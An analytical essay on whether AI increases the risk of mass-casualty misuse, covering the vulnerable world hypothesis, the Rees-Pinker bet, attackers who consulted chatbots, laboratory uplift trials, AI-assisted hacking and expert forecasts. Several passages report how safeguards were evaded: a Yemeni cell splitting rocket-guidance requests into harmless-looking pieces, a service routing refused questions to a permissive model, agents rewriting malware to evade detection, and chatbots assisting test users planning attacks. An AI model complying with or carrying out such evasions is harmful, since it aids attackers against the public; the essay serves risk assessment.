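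His general hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone opposes, and governments can't reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

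A weapon can meet this standard by being very easy to use or by being extremely destructive, as Bostrom's scenarios illustrate.

| Scenario | What it takes | What one use does | Is civilization vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | One unskilled person, one afternoon | Destroys a city | Definitely |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people, one year | Sets off one small, bulky nuclear bomb | Perhaps not, since most cities might escape |
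| Moderately easy "bio-doom" | Five semi-skilled people, one year | Can kill billions | Yes, probably within a few years |

Truck attacks are rare because few people want to commit them, but that protects the public only while each attack kills a limited number of people. Ten attackers a year who kill 20 people each cause 200 deaths. If each killed 100,000, the total would be a million. Bostrom's easy-nukes scenario requires only a few hundred people willing to destroy a city, or about one in every 25 million people alive.

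AI could matter here without being a black ball itself. It could be enough for AI to let five semi-skilled people finish in a year a task that would otherwise take a large team of specialists. So it matters a great deal whether AI can supply practical skill.

The weak point in Bostrom's argument is that he assumes such a weapon is possible. Nobody has shown that five semi-skilled people could ever make a pathogen that kills billions, with or without AI, and a thought experiment can't show how likely that is. Bostrom calls his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology has been moving the world towards anything like easy nukes.

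Bostrom writes that full protection against such inventions would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world, which is far more intrusive than the controls Kapoor and Narayanan reject. But he also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA, and on these his view is close to theirs.

### Rees, Pinker and a $400 bet

The British astronomer Martin Rees has warned since 2002 that biotechnology could let a few people cause a catastrophe. He predicted on the website Long Bets that, by the end of 2020, a case of "bioterror or bioerror" would begin that caused a million casualties within six months. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017.

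In their joint New Statesman article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), Rees argued that rare, extreme events dominate the risk, so steady improvements in health and safety can create false confidence. He most feared a deranged loner with biological expertise who did not care who became infected. Pinker replied that predictions of doom are easy to make and have always been wrong, and that people treat pessimists as more responsible than optimists. He also argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those who do have the "knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline" to make a superbug.

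This last argument is Pinker's best and the one that AI affects most directly. AI can supply knowledge and perhaps some skill, but it is less clear that it can supply the discipline to keep a dangerous project going for years.

Covid-19 then killed far more people than the bet required. A natural pandemic did not count, but a laboratory leak would have, and in January 2021 the two men agreed to wait for better evidence. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, who favours the leak theory, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had said that a leak was more likely than not. None had done so when Ridley wrote in December 2024. In a letter that month, *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, Pinker (2024) explained that they had taken their criterion from the forecasting site Metaculus, and added that "my winning the bet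 does not resolve the scientific question".

Pinker won the bet under a rule based on what agencies would say, although he personally put the chance of a lab leak at 60 percent. Rees also thought the odds had shifted toward a leak. The following June, a World Health Organization advisory group called spread from animals the best-supported explanation but did not consider the question closed, according to the University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies hamper our ability to prevent next pandemic* (2025).

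The result is clearer for deliberate misuse, because nobody carried out a biological attack on that scale, and the disputed alternative to a natural origin was an accident. But it is weak evidence for Pinker's general view, because fewer than four years remained when he accepted the bet. Even if the risk of such an attack had been 5 percent a year, he would have had about an 80 percent chance of winning.

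### Does the harm one person can do keep growing?

Rees and Bostrom both rely on the idea that technology increases the harm one person or a small group can do. In the joint article, Rees argues that the worst possible catastrophes have grown larger than ever as science advances and the world becomes more connected. His original prediction on Long Bets went further, as he expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster.

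The objection is that this measures what weapons can do rather than what individuals have done with them. The death tolls of actual attacks show no steady rise. Arsonists killed more than 400 people in the Abadan cinema in 1978 with fire, one of the oldest weapons. Timothy McVeigh's bomb killed 168 people in 1995, the driver in Nice killed 86 in 2016, and the gunman in Las Vegas killed 60 in 2017, including two who died of their injuries later. Nuclear bombs, by far the most powerful weapons, have stayed with governments. If thousands of people could have caused a biological disaster by 2020, none of them chose to. Either Rees greatly overestimated how many people were capable of it, or capable people are very rarely willing to do it.

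Defenders of the claim can answer that catastrophic risk depends on the most harm one attacker could do, not on past death tolls. That limit can rise for years before anyone reaches it. Nothing in the record of attacks on airliners before 11 September 2001 suggested that 19 men could kill nearly 3,000 people in a morning. Rees and Pinker agree in their article that complex plots usually fail because of mishaps, incompetence, defections and surveillance, but Rees points out that one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world.

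Individuals could have a capability that death counts don't reflect because no one has used it, but that possibility doesn't show that they have it. A more powerful weapon raises the harm one person can do only if that person can get it and make it work. Individuals have been unable to do this with nuclear weapons for 80 years. Whether they could do it with a contagious pathogen depends on how much skill and equipment the work requires and how much of that skill AI can supply. The best evidence on both comes from laboratories rather than records of past attacks.

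## What does the evidence on AI misuse show so far?

Since January 2025, investigators in several countries have said that attackers used a chatbot while preparing. Most of those attacks killed nobody but the attacker, and there is little sign that a chatbot made any of them deadlier. In laboratory trials, the language models in use in mid-2025 gave beginners modest help at most, but newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that held those beginners back. The clearest change so far is in hacking.

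### Attackers who asked a chatbot

On 1 January 2025 a US Army soldier shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the truck exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about explosives, ammunition and the legality of fireworks. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already on the internet, along with warnings. He had special forces training and used goods that anyone could buy, so the chatbot probably did little more than save him some searching.

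On 17 May 2025 a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber and injured four other people. Federal investigators said the suspects had used an AI chatbot to research explosives. They also accused a second man of supplying a large amount of the main chemical. He died in custody before trial. Information about this type of bomb had been public for decades, so the supply of the chemical probably mattered more than the chatbot.

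The deadliest of these attacks was in Delhi, where a car bomb near the Red Fort killed at least ten people on 10 November 2025. India's National Investigation Agency filed charges in May 2026. According to CSIS, the agency reportedly alleged that the main accused, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive rocket. Shortly before the attack, police had seized nearly three tonnes of explosives and bomb-making materials from people they linked to the same group. ChatGPT may have helped with a rocket that the group never used, but there is no public evidence that it made the car bomb possible.

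Other cases are smaller. In Pirkkala, Finland, a 16-year-old allegedly wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help in May 2025 before stabbing three girls at his school, all of whom survived. Prosecutors in New York said that a Long Island man arrested that June had used AI to build seven homemade explosive devices, which injured nobody. His case is more likely than the others to involve real uplift because he allegedly built the devices, but he could have learned much the same from manuals and videos.

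In February 2026 an 18-year-old shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier over violent content but decided not to tell the police. A shooting doesn't require a chatbot's help, so the case is little evidence about whether AI makes attackers more capable, but it shows the limits of relying on companies to report dangerous customers.

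Investigators' claims about chatbots in these cases are mostly allegations. The attackers in Las Vegas and Palm Springs are dead, so no criminal court will test the claims against them. Chat logs can prove that someone asked a question, but not that the answer changed what he did.

Some attackers would have used chatbots even if chatbots were no help. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's population. If attackers resemble everyone else, roughly one in ten would have used it in a given week, and more in rich countries. Police now look for chat logs and reporters write about them, so the number of known cases of attackers using chatbots would rise even if AI had no effect on violence.

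Chatbots also did not reliably refuse to help. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported in 2026 that eight in ten leading chatbots typically assisted test users who were planning violent attacks. If many would-be attackers had lacked only this kind of advice, there should have been more successful attacks by now. The cases involving guns, knives and simple bombs fit the older pattern, in which advice was rarely what attackers lacked.

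### 153 beginners in a laboratory

AI help could matter most for biological weapons, but no known attack provides evidence of whether it does. The best substitute is a trial that the research organization Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks trying to complete five tasks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

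The tasks were measuring out small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three were the core of the trial, because they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They got a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of which were irrelevant.

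Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from three companies, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was also available for the last two weeks. The companies' filters for dangerous requests were off, so refusals can't explain much of the result.

| Task completed | With AI models | Internet only | P-value |
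|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.76 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.06 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The P-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large in the models' favour if they made no difference. On the main measure, the group with AI did slightly worse, but so few people in either group finished that the comparison is very imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had about a one in three chance of detecting it. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish, so they overestimated both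 how well beginners would do and how much the models would help.

People with the models did better on other measures. They finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, also describes a positive trend that falls short of statistical significance.

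Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. That fits the idea that tacit knowledge is easier to pick up by watching someone than by reading. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think less of it, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped them.

Participants in the trial didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or hide from the police, which made their work easier than a real attacker's would be. But they could work only four hours a day and could not study at home, while a determined attacker might have years. They also had no special reason to persist after a failure.

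### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' chats and notebooks to find out whether the obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill or models that were wrong too often. They work with SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, and RAND.

Rodriguez and colleagues concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method before doing any bench work. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials and only 12 succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as requesting the correct materials, which made hands-on work look like the main problem. But many had ordered both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method. The 12 successes were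 41 percent of those 29, compared with 20 percent of the 60 who requested materials.

If all 60 had received and followed correct advice, and had then succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. The advice would also have helped with only one of the three core tasks. Still, part of what looked like a lack of tacit knowledge was a lack of correct advice, which better models can supply.

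Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes, and that they answer badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. Both improvements would help beginners most, because beginners are the least able to spot a wrong answer or ask a precise question. The reanalysis tested newer models on old questions, without new participants, so nobody has yet shown how much these improvements help people in the lab.

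SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, arguing in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not rely on inexperience to stop people. Their argument gets some support from the cell-growing task, which more than half the beginners managed even without AI, but not from the core sequence as a whole, which about 94 percent of all participants failed to complete in eight weeks.

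### Much larger gains on a screen

AI helps beginners far more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use only the internet, while others could also use models of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

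Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to more than 17 percent with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the increase in the percentage is closer to three and a half times. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who used only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were sometimes making the answers worse.

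This study also has weaknesses, since only ten people did the written and multiple-choice work and participants knew which condition they were in. Still, the gain is large, and its interval excludes zero effect by a wide margin. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work, which is a fair reading for mid-2025 models.

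Newer models can do more of the practical planning. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that require both biology and programming, and the leading models match or outperform human experts. In one laboratory test, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a liquid-handling robot used to assemble DNA. Such robots could replace some of the manual skill that the beginners in Cambridge lacked, although an attacker would need access to one.

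The results are less impressive for specialized design software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models. Many chose a suitable tool about 80 percent of the time when the question was simple, but all did worse when the question was part of a realistic project. Most could run the two tools in the study, though not reliably. Giving the models more biological detail did not consistently help, so even a knowledgeable attacker could struggle to get reliable results from them.

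No published laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to be as large as Active Site's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices only wrote plans. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage. The planning trial tested whether its new model, Beam, helped novices more than Kimi K3, which was already available. This is a sensible way to judge one release, but if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, each increase in help can look small while the total grows a great deal.

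### Hacking has changed faster

Hacking requires no laboratory, and an AI model can do much of the work itself. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

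Attackers exploited about twice as many flaws in 2026 as in 2025, even though the share exploited held steady at 1.4 percent. The total number of flaws increased from below 50,000 to 100,000, so the number exploited rose from fewer than 700 to 1,400. The 2026 figure could still grow, because attackers may exploit some of that year's flaws later.

The number of known flaws that defenders had to deal with roughly doubled, and so did the number that attackers exploited. The damage did not necessarily double, because an attacker needs only one way into a network and may use a new flaw in place of an old one. The figures also do not show how often attackers themselves used AI.

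Evidence of what hackers do with AI comes mainly from the companies that sell it. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the more dangerous hackers now differ from the rest in how well they organize AI agents to do the work, not in technical skill. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3 percent of the accounts, or about 560, were used to write malware and other attack tools. This figure doesn't measure how common such misuse is, because nobody knows how many hackers Anthropic missed, and one person can open several accounts.

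Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individual cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, Russian-speaking hackers whom the company links to state espionage targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Their AI agents watched for security products that recognized their malware, then rewrote it until the products no longer did. Defenders used to gain time whenever they identified a hacker's tools, but automated rewriting removes much of that time.

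Criminals did similar things for money. One suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another part of that operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours. Anthropic thinks that a year earlier, campaigns like these would have required many skilled people.

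These are much stronger signs of uplift than anything in the bombing cases. Investigators could see the models carrying out the hacking, while in Las Vegas and Palm Springs they could see only the questions the bombers had asked. But none of the hacking cases described here is known to have killed anyone. They involved stolen data, extortion and espionage, so AI-assisted hacking can rise sharply without changing the number of mass-casualty attacks.

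### Rockets and viruses

Anthropic also found people using its Claude models to develop weapons. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude instead of human engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell gave several copies of the model different jobs, such as writing code and reviewing it. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

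No manual could have helped in that way. Still, advice does not guarantee a working weapon, and Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded one. The cell already had expertise, rockets and somewhere to test them, which a lone attacker would lack. Anthropic's filters blocked many of the cell's requests but not all, partly because the cell split its work into harmless-looking pieces. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had also built simulation software that could run without Claude.

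The five biological cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not say that any of them meant harm. Some were studying how viruses become more dangerous, which can help both vaccine makers and weapons makers. One case involved a service for researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell its models. The service arranged to use a rival company's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

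All of the trials described above tested beginners, and their results may not apply to people with scientific training. A trained virologist can recognize a wrong answer and already knows how to handle cells. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, Anthropic takes the view that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross its threshold for help with new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, but was less sure of this than with earlier models.

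Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical. It can report only the misuse it detects, and it has reasons to present its models as powerful and its security team as good. Other companies also publish reports, but each chooses its own cases and definitions, so adding up their cases would not produce a reliable total. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how many people misuse AI in these ways, though they are good evidence of what some people can do with it.

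### Safeguards and a short record

Known misuse has rarely involved the strongest models so far. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved its Fable or Mythos models. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June 2026, and the report covers misuse only up to August, so hackers had less than three months to try it. The lack of cases may be due to good safeguards, the short time, or both.

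The safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, a model for general use, are stricter than those on most earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models describes extra restrictions on risky work in biology and cybersecurity. When the model's filters flag a life sciences research question, a weaker model answers instead, according to R&D World. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.1, the version without those limits, to selected American life sciences organizations by invitation.

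Lee and colleagues found that closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, often refused risky biology tasks in 2026. Earlier safeguards were less effective, and nearly 90 percent of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models of 2025. Little recorded misuse under the restrictions on closed models is weak evidence about what would happen once people can download equally capable models and alter them.

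It is also too early to see some kinds of plot. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the models that match experts on practical biology tasks are much newer. Aum Shinrikyo spent about five years on its weapons, and START often learns of chemical and biological plots only when a case reaches court years later. A similar project begun with a 2026 model would probably not appear in any public record yet. Simple attacks take days or weeks to prepare, so four years without a visible AI-driven rise in them is much better evidence that AI has not made them more common.

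## How far can a record of few catastrophes limit the risk from AI?

If an attack has never happened, its yearly chance can't have been very high, or it would probably have happened by now. Under the statistical rule of three, after n years without an event, one can be 95 percent confident that its yearly chance is no more than about 3/n. The rule follows because, if the yearly chance is p, the chance of n years in a row without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n.

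No terrorist group has exploded a nuclear bomb in the 81 years since 1945, so the upper limit is 3/81, or about 3.7 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of an attack within ten years would be 31 percent. Bunn's estimate of 3.4 percent a year is within the limit, though it looks too high for other reasons. The early decades arguably shouldn't count, because few groups then had any prospect of getting a weapon. Counting only the 35 years since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 raises the limit to 8.6 percent a year.

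A limit of a few percent is too high for a harm this large, though it might be good enough for a minor one. If a bomb killed 100,000 people, a 3.7 percent yearly chance would mean an average of 3,700 deaths a year, about two-thirds of the terrorism deaths that the Institute for Economics & Peace counted in 2025. Bringing the limit down to 0.1 percent a year would take 3,000 years without an attack. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), who study the rule in drug safety, explain that if none of n patients has a bad reaction, three of the next n still could.

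### From an upper limit to an estimate

The 3.7 percent is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes an example in which doctors give a new X-ray contrast agent to 167 patients and see no serious reactions. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent. But the doctors also know that the old agent caused reactions in 0.15 percent of patients, and they have some reason to expect the new one to be similar. Combining that knowledge with the 167 cases gives an estimate of 0.022 percent, about 80 times lower than the limit.

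Without such knowledge, the estimate depends on arbitrary choices. For nuclear terrorism, two standard ways of representing initial ignorance give average estimates of 1.2 and 0.6 percent a year from the same 81-year record.

Using the upper limit as an estimate can understate a danger. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the test's false-positive rate was the rule-of-three limit, she had a 1.8 percent chance of having the disorder. At the rate Winkler and colleagues thought most reasonable, her chance was 5.3 percent. The same mistake is possible with AI. Someone who took an upper limit of 3.7 percent as the yearly risk of some attack before AI, and then accepted a forecast of 1.5 percent with AI, would conclude that AI had made the world safer.

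### When the risk itself may have changed

The rule of three works only if the chance is the same every year, and a new technology may change that chance. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophic biological attack was 0.1 percent until late 2022, and chatbots then raised it to 10 percent. There would still be a 66 percent chance of no attack in the next four years. Including the quiet decades before 2022 would lengthen the record but add no information about the new risk.

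If only the four years since ChatGPT's release count, the record barely limits the risk. The 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for so few years, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 53 percent on the annual chance of a catastrophe. Most of the older record probably still applies to nuclear terrorism, because AI can't supply fissile material, but much less of it applies to biological weapons.

### Which technologies to count

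Another approach is to ask how often past technologies led to catastrophic misuse. This requires a reference class, a group of past cases that AI supposedly resembles. The table uses three rough lists and counts a technology if a non-state group has used it to kill thousands of people at once, a test that only airliners clearly meet.

| Reference class | Cases of catastrophic misuse | Share | 95 percent upper limit |
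|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 inventions of all kinds | 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Explosives, guns, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 0 of 5 | 0% | 45% |
| Cars, aeroplanes, telephones, the internet and encryption | 1 of 5 | 20% | 66% |

The low figure for all inventions comes mostly from things like zips and refrigerators, which nobody could use to kill thousands of people. The list of weapons is more relevant to the harm, but AI is not itself a weapon, and five cases are too few to show much. General-purpose tools are most like AI, but adding electricity and the printing press to that list would cut the share that led to a catastrophe from 20 to 14 percent. The one catastrophe on that list, which involved aircraft, came 98 years after the first powered flight.

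The famous precedents are also a biased sample. Cronin picked dynamite and the Kalashnikov because they stood out, which makes the spread of technology look more dangerous than it usually is. People who doubt warnings about AI tend to pick encryption or nuclear terrorism, where the predicted disasters did not happen, which makes warnings in general look foolish. A fair sample would include technologies that nobody worried about and dangerous ones that governments stopped early, but people rarely write histories of those.

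Clauset and Woodard used past attacks, rather than past technologies, as the reference class when they estimated the chance of an attack on the scale of 9/11. They still found a substantial chance when they used only data up to 1998, or took account of the type of weapon or the wealth of the country attacked. That makes the estimate more believable for the kinds of attack in the data. But the data contain no deliberate epidemic, so they can't show how likely one is.

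A better approach is to split the question into parts and find a reference class for each. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for an attack in which one to five people, acting without a larger organization, start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. It estimates how many people have relevant training, how many of them could make a virus, how many would try in a given year, and how often an attempt would cause an epidemic. There is some evidence on most of these parts, even though no such attack has ever happened.

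### Would anyone be left to record it?

An attack that wiped out humanity would leave nobody to write it down. Everyone who studies the past therefore finds that no such event has happened, however likely it was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this leads people to underestimate the risk of disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. If P is the chance of the disaster in some period and Q is the chance that humanity survives it, they calculate the size of the underestimate as:

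**(1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q**

If a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of happening and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it, the true risk is 5.5 times what survivors would infer from their own past. As the chance of survival approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record cannot be used to reliably estimate the risk of events that would certainly kill everyone.

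The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that long survival is also evidence that the true rate of disasters is low. This cancels out the tendency of survivors to find fewer disasters in their past than the true rate would suggest. Thomas imagines a Martian who is in no danger and watches many generations of Earthlings live without a fatal eruption. The Martian should conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. An Earthling who knows the same history has the same evidence about volcanoes, so should reach the same conclusion.

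Thomas's argument is persuasive, though other philosophers dispute its premise about how people should reason from their own existence. The dispute hardly matters for the attacks discussed here, because if an attack kills thousands, billions of people remain to record it, so Q is practically 1. Even with P at 50 percent and Q at 99.9 percent, the formula gives a factor of 1.0005.

The effect could be large for an engineered pandemic that killed everyone. But people have been able to engineer viruses for only a few decades, so the record would give a weak limit on that risk even if Thomas is entirely right.

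### How much do four quiet years tell us?

A historical estimate is still a useful starting point that direct evidence can revise. The usual method is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds of one hypothesis against another by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first than under the second.

Large attacks may have been rare because few people want to commit them, in which case AI changes little, or because few of the people who want to commit them have the skill, in which case AI raises the risk. Someone who has no idea which explanation is right would start by giving each a 50 percent chance. The table shows how much four years of cheap AI without a large attack should change those odds, depending on how dangerous they think AI would be if the second explanation is right.

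| Yearly risk if intent is the limit | Yearly risk if skill is the limit | Chance of four quiet years, intent | Chance of four quiet years, skill | Belief in intent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 1% | 99.4% | 96.1% | 51% |
| 1% | 10% | 96.1% | 65.6% | 59% |
| 1% | 30% | 96.1% | 24.0% | 80% |

The top row shows Righetti's estimated rates without and with AI help. At those rates, four years without an attack provide almost no evidence for either hypothesis, because such a period is likely under both. It would take about 160 years without an attack to raise the probability of the intent hypothesis to 80 percent, but a single attack would raise the probability of the skill hypothesis from 50 to about 87 percent.

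The years without a large attack are evidence against the most alarming view, that AI makes such an attack 30 percent likely every year, but they are weaker evidence than the table suggests. The models of 2023 and 2024 could not supply much practical skill, so even someone sure that skill is the limit would not have expected attacks then. If we count only the past year, the probability in the bottom row that intent is the limit rises to 59 percent instead of 80.

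Laboratory trials can change estimates of the risk faster, because they directly test whether AI supplies skill. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to estimate the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, before and after they learned the results of Active Site's trial with 153 beginners. Among the 65 who answered twice, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, with 26 people lowering their estimate, 30 keeping it and nine raising it.

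A modest cut was reasonable at the time, but some of it may now need reversing, because newer models give beginners better advice.

### What experts forecast

Several groups published forecasts of AI-enabled harm in 2025 and 2026. The best known is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Such generalists are often called superforecasters because of their record in prediction tournaments.

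The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5 percent assuming AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

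| Forecast | Event | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths, in 2028 | 46 experts, 22 superforecasters | Median expert 0.3%; 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, in 2028 | 47 experts, 30 superforecasters | Median 0.3%, then 0.2% |
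| Righetti | Epidemic started by one to five attackers, over 10,000 deaths, per year | The author; 11 reviewers | 0.15%, or 1.0% with strong AI help; reviewers' medians 0.1% and 0.6% |

These estimates are close together, but they are not independent. Righetti also co-wrote the institute's study, and the institute helped run the survey of his reviewers. Historical data can't check the estimates, since it would take about 1,000 years without a catastrophe to bring the rule-of-three limit down to 0.3 percent. The ranges are also wide. Righetti's estimate of 1.0 percent has a 90 percent range from 0.15 to about 13 percent.

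His model helps explain why a large gain in skill might raise the risk less than proportionally. With strong AI help, the number of people who could engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only about sevenfold. The risk rises less because he assumes that biologists with doctorates are several times more likely to try than people who gain the ability through AI. That assumption is debatable, because the newcomers would not have gone through years of supervised training.

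There is also some reason to doubt the 1.5 percent figure. AI had passed the virology test by the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey, yet the median answer to a slightly broader question was still 0.3 percent. The groups of participants differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that people overestimate how much a future test result will alarm them.

The experts in the 2025 study thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, their median forecast of the risk was 1.25 percent a year. With stronger protection against misuse and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, it fell to 0.4 percent. But the scenario with safeguards also required developers to keep the leading models closed, so the lower figure is less reassuring when open models are only months behind.

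Two surveys from 2026 gave far higher estimates, mostly because they asked about much broader events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. Participants most often thought of critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, and less often of deliberate use of AI as a weapon. For a catastrophe, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, the median expert gave 0.08 percent if AI progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid.

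Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, those who rated weapons and cyberattacks gave a 21 percent chance that AI would lead to a catastrophe of this kind by 2030, or 12 percent if governments and companies took practical precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses with no deaths, and the category includes weapons that governments use. The averages are means, which a few very high answers can pull up. If nine people say 1 percent and one says 90 percent, the mean is 9.9 percent and the median is 1 percent. Experts gave all 24 risks in the survey at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe even with precautions, which suggests that the scale pushed answers upwards.

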